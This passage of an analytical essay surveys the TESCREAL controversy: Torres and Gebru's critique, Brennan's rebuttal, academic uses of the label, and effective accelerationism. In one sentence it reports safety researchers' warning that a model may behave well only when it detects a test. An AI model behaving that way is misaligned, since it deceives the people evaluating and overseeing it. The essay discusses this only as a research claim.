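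People also use "conspiracy theory" more loosely, for reasoning in which every association confirms the theory and no denial counts against it. Sennesh and Hughes have a better case in this sense, especially against other people's versions of the critique. Troy called the men's-rights and pick-up-artist communities "near-adjacent" to the bundle because they, too, often attract contrarian young men. Torres did something similar on a smaller scale. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Torres held it against Luke Muehlhauser in the explanatory thread that he had worked for an organisation with funding from Thiel.

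"Nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist," Torres writes in a later defence, adding that many of them don't use the word because the belief is so ordinary to them, just as nobody bothers to announce that the Earth is round. On that view, an engineer who denies being a transhumanist only shows how ingrained the belief is. A reader on LessWrong took Torres's own definition of transhumanism and guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of adults in Silicon Valley, and fewer than 20 per cent of employees at technology companies, would accept it. Both estimates are impressions, but a survey could decide between them, which makes Torres's claim easier to test than a conspiracy theory usually is.

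Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in July 2025 on Bungacast, a politics podcast, which released the episode to non-subscribers that November as *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Only one of the five questions in the programme's outline is about what is wrong with the acronym. Three others concern the limits of "bourgeois futurism", what an alternative might be, and whether technology is advancing as fast as people suppose. The remaining question is why it is wrong to worry about future transhumanism when there are present technologies to deal with. Researchers in AI ethics usually direct that complaint at longtermists, but here it is directed at people who are alarmed by transhumanists.

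### What Brennan concedes

Brennan's essay, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, appeared in June 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area and has friends who work at Anthropic. Brennan is therefore well placed to know what people in the movement believe, but also has a stake in the dispute.

Brennan begins with the best case for the label. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Brennan says the two could hardly have this argument without agreeing on a lot. Both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that matter most to it, and that intelligences descended from ours can and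 should spread to the stars.

Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would be struck less by how Republicans and Democrats differ than by their shared belief that citizens should elect their rulers and may criticise them. Children learn about that belief, liberal democracy, at school. Nobody teaches the equivalent for Silicon Valley, so an outsider can read Yudkowsky or Andreessen without ever having heard of transhumanism. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL concept can clear up the resulting confusion.

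The analogy also shows how little one can predict from such a label. Someone who knows only that both American parties believe in liberal democracy cannot predict how either will vote on taxes. Likewise, someone who knows only the assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share cannot tell which of them wants to shut down the data centres.

### One movement or several

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. Effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, but Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them.

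At about the time the essay came out, Torres published answers to common questions, which said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and not about AGI or longtermism, would not count as TESCREALists. Torres said they had never claimed that everyone who identified with one or more of the letters should count. That limit is sensible and would exclude the donor to malaria charities, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper Torres and Gebru had published in April 2024, which applies the word to anyone who appears to endorse any of the seven ideologies. One effective altruist who had followed Torres's work for some time said that Brennan's description matched their impression of how people used the word, and that Torres now seemed to be trying to use it more carefully. Another, from Washington, D.C., said the whole portrait did not resemble the people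 they knew there, and wondered whether it fitted the San Francisco part of the movement better.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same objection as a joke, saying he had "never in my life met a cosmist" but was apparently great friends and in cahoots with them. As a comment on social life this is fair, since cosmism has no community comparable to the one around LessWrong. Torres answers that it doesn't need one. They describe modern cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermists give their hopes for space a more explicit ethical basis. If so, the letter C adds no one to the bundle.

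### Thought experiments and plans

Torres's case that these beliefs are dangerous depends heavily on what they might permit. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that longtermism, "if taken literally", could justify a wide range of extreme actions. The examples Brennan discusses include Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the certain deaths of many living people, and Yudkowsky's claim that it would be better to torture one person than to let specks of dust get into the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe.

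Brennan thinks Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, whose practitioners routinely invent repugnant cases to find where our intuitions conflict with our principles. They ask, for example, whether to tell the truth to a Nazi at the door, or whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire. Brennan says a series of studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel has shown that most ethicists then ignore the results in their own lives.

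Brennan points out a weakness in this defence. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of their conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger." In Brennan's account, a habit called "getting off the crazy train" protects them. It means refusing to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous, because someone who concludes that genocide is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to choose the stopping point, and that everyone becomes uncomfortable when the subject comes up.

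Brennan is more persuasive on the arithmetic. Torres's calculation from Bostrom's numbers is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs every other consideration. Philosophers mostly treat it as a paradox to escape, and Brennan cites as an example a paper by Teruji Thomas and Nick Beckstead, one of longtermism's founders. People who have changed their careers because of AI do not think the probability is tiny. They generally expect very powerful AI well before 2100. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, the expected deaths among people already alive number 800 million, which is enough to justify worry without counting digital descendants. Torres didn't invent the calculation, since Bostrom published it, but it is poor evidence of what motivates most people who work on AI safety.

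Brennan says that the whole effective altruist community condemned Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this dismissed the problem too easily. Bankman-Fried was admired and influential in the movement, and the reader thought he probably would not have committed one of the largest frauds in history if the movement had not existed. Others replied that he looked like an ordinary white-collar criminal, overconfident and working in an industry with few controls, and that some of his last investments made no sense even for someone indifferent to risk. Both sides could be right, since effective altruism may have motivated him to make a fortune but not to steal.

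### Fundraising, facts and the shape of utopia

Torres had also described the movement's efforts to gain influence. Brennan lists these as taking part in governments and the United Nations, raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists, recruiting good communicators, and avoiding needless controversy. Brennan replies that all social movements do these things and that no dark conspiracy is needed to explain them. This is correct about the methods, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the aims are harmful, because competent and polite advocacy makes a harmful aim more likely to succeed.

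Brennan then argues that most of the dispute over aims is really about facts. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. By Brennan's reckoning, someone who cares mainly about people alive today might respond by doing a little more about the climate than we do, while a longtermist ought to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Brennan says the only reason longtermists don't campaign for one is that they think other dangers, such as AI, are greater. Torres disagrees about AI and so worries more about the climate, and Brennan concludes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

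This works for a choice between two threats to everyone's survival, but less well for a choice between AI and malaria, where a person has to decide how much weight to give future people relative to children who are ill today. Brennan answers that the big effective altruist funders pay for both kinds of work, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the money, and they can't do that from facts about AI alone.

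Brennan also departs from the factual diagnosis, and by the end of the essay, after a long attack on Torres's proposals, describes the disagreement as "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia ought to look like. Torres had called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and, in another article, for ending economic growth and attempts to control nature. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care, and to everyone else whose life depends on a machine or a cheap daily pill. They also point out that Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, while condemning Yudkowsky for saying how such a treaty might have to be enforced.

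These are hard questions for Torres, though Brennan allows that Torres may have written more strongly than they meant. The questions have no bearing on whether the seven beliefs belong together, and they don't apply to Gebru, who wants engineers to build well-scoped systems, not to end technology. The essay largely sets her aside because Torres has written far more, and it doesn't answer her engineering argument that nobody can test a system meant to do anything at all.

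### The missing answer on eugenics

The Asterisk essay doesn't mention Gebru and Torres's claim about eugenics. It only lists technologies for selecting genes among the things that people in Silicon Valley argue about. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a reply to the claim, Brennan said they had written one, but that it was cut from the article for flow and was on their blog.

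The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had answered the argument directly the year before. The blogger traces effective altruism to William MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. The blogger takes Torres to be arguing that because an early user of the word "transhumanism" favoured eugenics, and later movements drew on transhumanists, those movements are tainted by eugenics too. The blogger replies that by this logic, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would also be a eugenicist, and adds that the philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, yet nobody rejects his other ideas for that reason.

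*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, written by an effective altruist, applies the same method to the critics. It traces Gebru and Torres's language about secular millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would count against their critique too.

These objections don't refute the 2024 paper, because Gebru and Torres do not rely on ancestry alone. They also cite present attitudes, including the community's preoccupation with IQ. Each piece of such evidence has to be checked, and it isn't always accurate. The forum reader who had rejected the conspiracy charge saw a sign of sympathy for "liberal eugenics" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which they remembered as having a whole chapter on improving human intelligence by selective breeding. Others looked it up and found that the chapter surveys possible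 routes to superintelligence and gives selective breeding one paragraph. In it, Bostrom says that a large programme would face major political and moral hurdles and that biotechnology would make it pointless anyway. The reader admitted the mistake and said they had been thinking of genetic selection.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "eugenics" itself. Another forum reader observed that analytic philosophers often find it acceptable for parents to use genetic technology to have healthier or more able children, while scholars elsewhere in the humanities tend to be horrified. Both groups may call this eugenics, but only the second means it as an accusation, as Torres does. In the LessWrong post, Torres concedes that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to see TESCREAL as a term of abuse, since they and Gebru introduced it to describe people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous.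 A commenter replied that Torres had documented the movement's hopes for space in detail but had given no sources there for these much graver charges.

### A family quarrel

Torres replies to the complaint about lumping people together by saying that disagreement is normal within a family. The LessWrong post illustrates this with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley. One guest wants a superintelligence that will let people upload their minds and live forever. Another is content for machines to replace us as long as they are conscious, and a third insists on a pause until the machines share our values. Some of the arguments become heated, and one guest storms out. Yet Torres writes that they all want superintelligence eventually and hope that conscious posthumans will fill the universe.

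Torres's description fits a certain kind of party, but Torres chose the guests and left out the effective altruist who funds malaria nets and the engineer who has never heard of any of these ideas.

Torres made the same point to Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published in May 2026. In April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen each blamed the other's camp for the climate around the attack. Torres compared the feud to a bitter quarrel between relatives who "share most everything else."

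In the same article, Brennan called it dishonest to group Andreessen with their own community. In Brennan's view, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to take apart the asteroid belt and build a home for immortals who want for nothing. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan said. This is hard to reconcile with the Asterisk essay, which said Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assumed that the future was about to become very strange. If Andreessen expects only another internet, he doesn't share that assumption, and much of the concession no longer holds.

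Even so, Brennan accepted much of the family comparison. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," they said, adding that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so close to his. Brennan also described parties at which half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity extinct. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who also spoke to Religion News Service, was more critical and called the framework "highly polemical".

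Brennan was most annoyed by Torres's insistence that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky are in favour of extinction, and called Yudkowsky one of the most anti-death people they had ever met. Torres and Brennan disagree about what counts as survival. For Torres, our species will have died out if digital beings replace biological humans, however pleasant that future may be for the digital beings. Brennan thinks that an upload with their memories, personality and preferences could still be the same person. They said Torres was entitled to believe otherwise, but objected to Torres's vitriol and condescension in saying so.

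## How academic papers use or reject the label

Sennesh, Hughes and Brennan published their objections on a blog and in a magazine, but academic authors have mostly been less combative. Some treat Gebru and Torres's history as established and build on it. Others cite it in a sentence and move on to a question they find more useful. Few have disputed it at length, and scholars disagree about why.

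### Racism and the scope of AI safety

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, takes the movement's eugenic roots as settled and offers new evidence on a related question, whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They also stated which results would count against their expectations. For example, they expected researchers to discuss racial harm as a matter of bias, and said they would be wrong if papers on the subject used the vocabulary of safety.

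Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Among the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it a central topic, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, three described racial harm in safety terms.

These numbers support the complaint that AI safety researchers currently say very little about racism. Silva and Oduro also say that the omission is "not an accident" but follows from the movement's intellectual roots. They rely on Gebru and Torres for this claim, because the count would be the same if safety researchers ignored race for some other reason.

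One possible reason is that machine-learning research as a whole rarely focuses on race. Three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers. The other seven conferences published about 114, or roughly one in 600 of their 67,582 papers. At that rate, a random group of 2,182 machine-learning papers would contain about four, so finding none among the safety papers is a small shortfall.

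The category definitions probably explain part of this. The models had to put each paper in exactly one category, and their instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racism in a "safe" chatbot would tend to count as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision. The problem affects the vocabulary finding less, since that finding covers all the race-focused papers, regardless of category.

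They also quote two prominent scientists on their priorities. Max Tegmark said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about AI, called replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These quotes are better evidence of why safety researchers neglect racism than anything in the history of eugenics. Readers can object to this ranking of dangers whatever they think of Julian Huxley, but anyone who thinks extinction is reasonably likely might share it.

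Silva and Oduro also draw on more recent history, citing work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping sources of money. Such a community could easily come to share blind spots, whatever its members' intellectual ancestors believed. Ahmed and Torres both contributed to the *First Monday* special issue that contained the TESCREAL paper, and discussed it together on Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

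### From AI to psychedelic medicine

The label reached a field far from AI in 2023, months before *First Monday* published the paper. *TESCREAL hallucinations* (Devenot, 2023) applied it to the companies turning psychedelic drugs into psychiatric medicines. Neşe Devenot is a literary scholar who has written about psychedelics since 2010 and has worked in bioethics.

According to Devenot, leading figures in both AI and psychedelics promise to help with political polarisation, the rise of fascism, environmental damage and mental illness, all of which Devenot associates with rising inequality. But Devenot says the main funders are building the psychedelics industry to extract wealth, which would make inequality worse. Devenot uses the TESCREAL worldview to explain this contradiction, calling it the "court philosophy" of a global oligarch class, a doctrine that excuses present inequality for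 the sake of a future in distant galaxies.

Devenot draws on interviews, blog posts, podcasts and press releases in which leaders of the psychedelics industry describe the future they want. Devenot compares this material with the earlier hype over antidepressants such as Prozac, which lacked the utopian and esoteric promises that now surround psychedelics, and concludes that TESCREALism is a driving force in major parts of the industry.

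The comparison does suggest that something distinguishes psychedelics from antidepressants, but the utopianism has a more obvious source in the 1960s. Enthusiasts then promised that LSD would transform society, decades before effective altruism existed. (The two traditions may have mixed early on, since Timothy Leary, the best-known of those enthusiasts, later campaigned for space migration and longer life.) Press releases are also better evidence of how executives talk than of why they design a business as they do.

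In *The shifting fortunes of corporate psychedelia* (2025), Sandy Brian Hager explains the same industry through finance. For-profit psychedelic medicine boomed from 2016 to late 2021 and then slumped until late 2024. Hager attributes the cycle to capitalisation, in which investors value a company by what they expect it to earn. If that is right, founders have a commercial reason to make enormous promises, whether or not anyone in the company shares the ideology. Falling expectations also explain the slump more easily than ideology does, because Silicon Valley didn't give up its ideas about the future in 2021. Hager and Devenot could both be right, since some investors may have been believers, but Devenot's account needs evidence that the belief changed what they did.

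The philosopher Yogi Hale Hendlin used the word even more loosely in 2024, in a review for the journal *Biosemiotics* of a book on the philosophy of waste. Hendlin complained that TESCREALists over-engineer their solutions and ignore the human causes of social problems. The label here means little more than excessive faith in technical fixes, and "techno-optimism" could replace it without losing much of the argument.

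### Separating AI safety from one conception of it

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, neither adopt nor dismiss the label. They describe two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, and list each side's complaints about the other. They wanted to calm the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, which had worsened after the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

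The paper reports that the Ethics side claims a flawed ideology lies at the core of Alignment's research and undermines its moral and intellectual legitimacy. The Alignment side replies that this charge is unfair and conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed.

Bristow and colleagues think that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together". One person may hold both kinds, and a field with objectionable origins may develop in a valuable direction, or the reverse. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to separate the good ideas from the bad.

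Rawls distinguished a concept from the conceptions people form of it. A concept is general and rather vague, so nearly everyone can accept it. Most people agree, for instance, that a society should be just, but they disagree about what people deserve or which inequalities are fair. They share one concept of justice but hold different conceptions of it.

Bristow and colleagues say that the ideas under the TESCREAL umbrella belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in human history and of whether AGI is desirable. The basic concept of AI safety is, roughly, that AI should not cause serious harm. Turning this into a research programme requires deciding which harms matter most, who is likely to suffer them, and whether anyone should build AGI at all, and different answers produce different conceptions.

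Someone who rejects that view has good reason to reject that conception of AI safety, but still needs another account of how to stop AI from doing harm. Gebru's proposal that engineers should build well-scoped systems they can test is such an account, and is therefore also a conception of AI safety, even if she would prefer another name for it.

The distinction also helps with individual claims. Some AI safety researchers warn that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Whether they are right about the software does not depend on whether posthumans ought to fill the galaxy. But the claim that a minute reduction in extinction risk matters more than ending poverty loses most of its support if one stops counting Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ future people. Objecting to this second claim does not by itself give a critic reason to doubt the first.

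Gebru and Torres could accept all of this and still object that the ideology determined which risks received money and attention. A warning about deceptive models may be correct and still take up more of the research budget than it deserves. Separating concept from conception doesn't answer this objection about priorities.

People also disagree about what the concept covers. Bristow and colleagues observe that using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that biased police software is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also have doubts about "ethics", "alignment" and "long term". In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) raises a similar objection to "frontier AI", the industry's usual name for its most capable models, and urges people to reject the phrase. If the two sides can't agree on what "safety" means, they share less of a concept than Rawls's example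 of justice suggests.

Bristow and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how far the ideology reaches into the field. They point out that Gebru and Torres are themselves unsure how many AI developers and researchers endorse the bundle. In the meantime, they ask critics to acknowledge good faith where it exists and to offer "viable paths to redemption". By using the word "redemption", they concede a good deal to Gebru and Torres, because it implies wrongdoing.

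### Judging executives by what they write

Pérez-Urbina (2025) takes a different approach in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examining what powerful people say and ignoring where the ideas came from. He discusses transhumanism, longtermism and effective accelerationism, but doesn't use the word TESCREAL or cite Gebru and Torres. His "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems.

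The doctrine has four parts, each taken from an earlier critic of technology. "Tech goggles" make social problems look like technical ones. "Solutionism" is the search for a single fix. "Techno-chauvinism" is the belief that the technical fix is better than any other, and the "cult of technology" is a nearly religious confidence in what machines will do. Pérez-Urbina thinks each part encourages the next. Anyone can hold these beliefs without wanting to become posthuman, so the doctrine covers many people the TESCREAL bundle would leave out.

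Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with direct power over how companies fund and build AI, mostly chief executives and investors. He found 32 suitable texts of at least 750 words, all published since 2017. He then chose two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Marc Andreessen, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Elon Musk is missing because he had published nothing long enough.

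He then coded individual sentences for the attitudes they express, giving the more central or forceful attitudes a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, so the essay scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Its answers to worries about AI might add 2 points, for a total of 10 in favour of the doctrine. If the sentences against the doctrine add up to 5, the essay's "adherence" is 10 − 5 = 5. Its "balance" is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, or 5/15, where 0 means a completely one-sided text and 0.5 an even one.

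Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged some risk, but all of them managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured the doctrine. Only Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged none. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time, and the most extreme scores in both directions came after the launch of ChatGPT.

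Gebru and Torres's argument would lead readers to expect utopian promises about AI, but so would the obvious commercial motive of people who sell it. Pérez-Urbina also mentions an older explanation, the "Californian Ideology", which Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described in the 1990s as a blend of free-market politics and faith that technology would liberate individuals. This ideology explains much of Andreessen's manifesto without any reference to eugenics.

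The two frameworks differ most over Anthropic. Pérez-Urbina scores Andreessen's manifesto and Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI safety summit near opposite ends of his range. He classes Amodei's long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism", which hopes for a great deal from technology but insists that laws and institutions must steer it. Torres, who judges people more by their affiliations, told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Torres's account treats Amodei and Andreessen as holding related views but disagreeing about how to reach shared goals, while Pérez-Urbina sees them as disagreeing about whether society should control technology at all, a difference that matters considerably to lawmakers. He warns, however, that the benign version could be a more sophisticated way for the industry to remain in charge of its own oversight.

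Fourteen texts is a small sample, and the scores depend on one researcher's choice of weights. For example, proposing a technical solution to a risk counts as 2 points in favour of the doctrine, so an engineer who suggests a better safety test would look like a techno-supremacist unless the rest of the essay offset those points. Pérez-Urbina says the scores are rough guides to where to read closely and don't measure anyone's private beliefs. An executive may also write differently for a summit than for a blog.

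In one close reading, he examines a passage from Altman's *The Intelligence Age* that summarises human history as learning to melt sand and turn it into thinking machines. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses the same passage and reaches a similar conclusion. By beginning with sand, Altman makes AGI look like the natural result of thousands of years of progress, although particular companies decided to build it and particular investors decided to pay for it. A critic can show this from Altman's own sentences, but needs many more steps to trace his views back to Francis Galton.

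### The missing scholarly debate

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that academics had written detailed cases for taking the risk of extinction seriously, while sceptics had mostly replied in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the sceptical position, with a few exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

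They therefore tried to do it themselves, setting out as premises and conclusions the three sceptical arguments they thought most popular. The best known is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and they quote Gebru among those who make it. One of its premises is that such talk increases hype and investment. They found no evidence for this, and thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the investment, which then worried people. None of the three arguments concerns where the movement's beliefs came from.

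Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in how the dispute turns out. But others can easily check the gap in the literature, and researchers who distrust the extinction argument have noticed something similar. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, describe Gebru and Torres's paper as a "normative mapping" of where the existential-risk debate came from. They say that existing work outlines the scenarios and sorts their supporters by ideology, but pays little attention to what would have to be true for the scenarios to happen.

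To fill that gap, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases, found 233 publications and narrowed them down to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They asked how each paper defined AI, what probabilities it gave, and which social and material conditions it took into account. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support and described AI as though it were a person. Few considered data centres, corporate power or politics. This is a serious criticism of the literature, and it doesn't depend on what the papers' authors believe about IQ. It may not apply to the best versions of the argument, however, because the review left out books and blog posts, which dominate this debate.

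They also lump people together in the way critics of the label complain about. They write that Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen, Altman, Bostrom and Toby Ord "stem from the Longtermist movement", and that the ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Yet Andreessen and Vance want nearly the opposite policy from Ord. Andreessen acknowledges no risk from AI in his manifesto, and Vance, as Pérez-Urbina reports, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he was there to discuss opportunity and not safety.

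Seth Lazar, the philosopher who called the TESCREAL framework "highly polemical", told Religion News Service that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He said there had been little "serious intellectual engagement" with it, and put this down to the pair's habit of going after their critics online.

Torres replied that the idea is "relatively new" and that people are using it with "growing frequency". Torres said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and saw good reason to be "a bit upset" about a movement they consider dangerous, powerful and often racist.

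That is a reasonable defence of the tone, because a polemic can be accurate, but it doesn't address the missing parts of the history. Bareis and colleagues, for instance, trace the contest between humans and machines to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person. A researcher could want to build human-level AI because of Turing without knowing or caring what the extropians thought.

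Lazar's explanation is hard to check, since nobody can count the papers that scholars decided not to write. Some scholars do seem to have been nervous. Bristow and colleagues withheld seven of their references, and the names of everyone who had commented on their work, because the topic was sensitive. But they cite some of those references for Alignment's dismissals of AI ethics researchers, so the hostility came from more than one side.

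No peer-reviewed equivalent of Brennan's essay seems to have appeared, which also has less dramatic explanations. *First Monday* published the paper only in 2024, and academic replies take time. Rationalists and effective altruists usually argue on their own forums, where many did answer it. Philosophers may also think there is nothing to refute, because the origins of a belief have so little to do with its truth.

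Torres is probably right that use of the label is growing, but writers can use it without engaging with the argument behind it. *Whose Safety?* depends on the eugenics claim in Gebru and Torres's paper. Bareis and colleagues mention the paper to say what work of its kind leaves out, and other writers cite it only for the remark that AI's enthusiasts and its catastrophists have something in common. A citation count would treat all of these alike, making the paper look more influential without adding support for the history it presents.

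The label may also soon gain standing from a reference work. As of May 2026, Torres had an entry on TESCREAL forthcoming in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia* that links the bundle to all of the leading AI companies. Students tend to treat reference works as neutral, but this entry is by one of the two people who invented the term.

### What a test would look like

A survey could show whether people who hold one of the seven beliefs tend to hold the others, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for which AI experts rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The results include a map of which answers tended to occur together. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers answered very differently from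 the other experts. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.

Those statements are about AI, so they can't show whether people who fear it also want to live forever. But a researcher could use the same method with statements about re-engineering the body, uploading minds, settling space and the moral importance of future people. The survey would need to cover employees of AI companies, effective altruists who work on poverty, and a comparison group of engineers in another industry. If Gebru and Torres are right, someone who accepts one of the beliefs should be considerably more likely to accept the rest, and the beliefs should be more common among people building AGI than among the other engineers. The results would also bear on Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist.

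Documents can also provide evidence of influence. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which predates the label, examines the literature on whether AI systems could have rights or moral standing. Keyword searches found transhumanism in only 15 of the publications (5.6 per cent) and "effective altruism" in 7 (2.6 per cent). Because keyword searches miss writers who absorb an idea without naming it, the history also looks at whom particular authors cited. Six of the seven references in a 2011 article by Brian Tomasik were to people associated with the transhumanist and effective altruist communities. Tomasik opposes creating digital minds, although he had read the same people as those who favour it, so shared reading is poor evidence that writers have the same goal.

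Showing that the beliefs caused anyone to build or fund anything requires evidence about decisions; even a strong correlation between the beliefs would not be enough. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, describes how Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, came to treat AI safety as a priority. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind because of *Superintelligence*, a book by the transhumanist Bostrom, and an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The book thus helped to direct a very large amount of money. Karnofsky found no academic field with the relevant expertise, and knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom or the staff of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

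Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* gives a more suspicious account of the same connection, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders and funders presented transhumanist aims first as humanitarian work and later as longtermism. She says they also replaced transhumanism's optimism about technology with a concern for safety, while continuing to advocate the same technologies. Her argument depends on deliberate concealment, which Gebru and Torres's does not. Karnofsky's own account points to a more ordinary explanation, since he says he read a book, found it persuasive and changed his priorities in public.

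His decision was about funding safety research, however, while Gebru and Torres are trying to explain the race to build AGI. Altman has given more direct testimony about that race. Religion News Service quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. If Altman's recollection is accurate, Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, helped bring about the company whose work he now wants to stop.

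## Accelerationists who took the label for themselves

Marc Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", which is the best-documented case of an accelerationist adopting the word. Academic critics usually have to infer from essays, careers and donations whether an investor holds the beliefs in the bundle, but Andreessen seemed to claim them openly. The label "e/acc" became far more common than "TESCREAList" among people who share his politics.

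### Effective accelerationism

The tag "e/acc" stands for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. The earliest known reference to the movement is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. One of them posted as "Beff Jezos", a spoonerism of Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's followers mock people who urge caution about AI as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

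Verdon says the movement is rooted in thermodynamics. Torres explains Verdon's reasoning in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in December 2023. Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter tends to organise itself in ways that use up energy more efficiently, which would make life's appearance unsurprising. He extends the idea to intelligence, then to companies and capitalism, and finally to a civilisation spread across galaxies, which would use up more energy than anything before it. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He thinks AGI is probably the best way to climb it.

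Torres objects that England never applied his theory to economics, and that Verdon infers what people ought to do from what the universe does. The second objection is enough to defeat the argument, because entropy will increase whether or not anyone builds AGI, so the physics is no reason to hurry.

The movement's practical programme doesn't depend on the physics. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Accelerationists oppose regulation and want companies to release advanced systems openly, so that many good AIs can restrain a bad one. A person could agree with all of this because they distrust governments or own shares in AI start-ups, without knowing anything about Jeremy England's physics.

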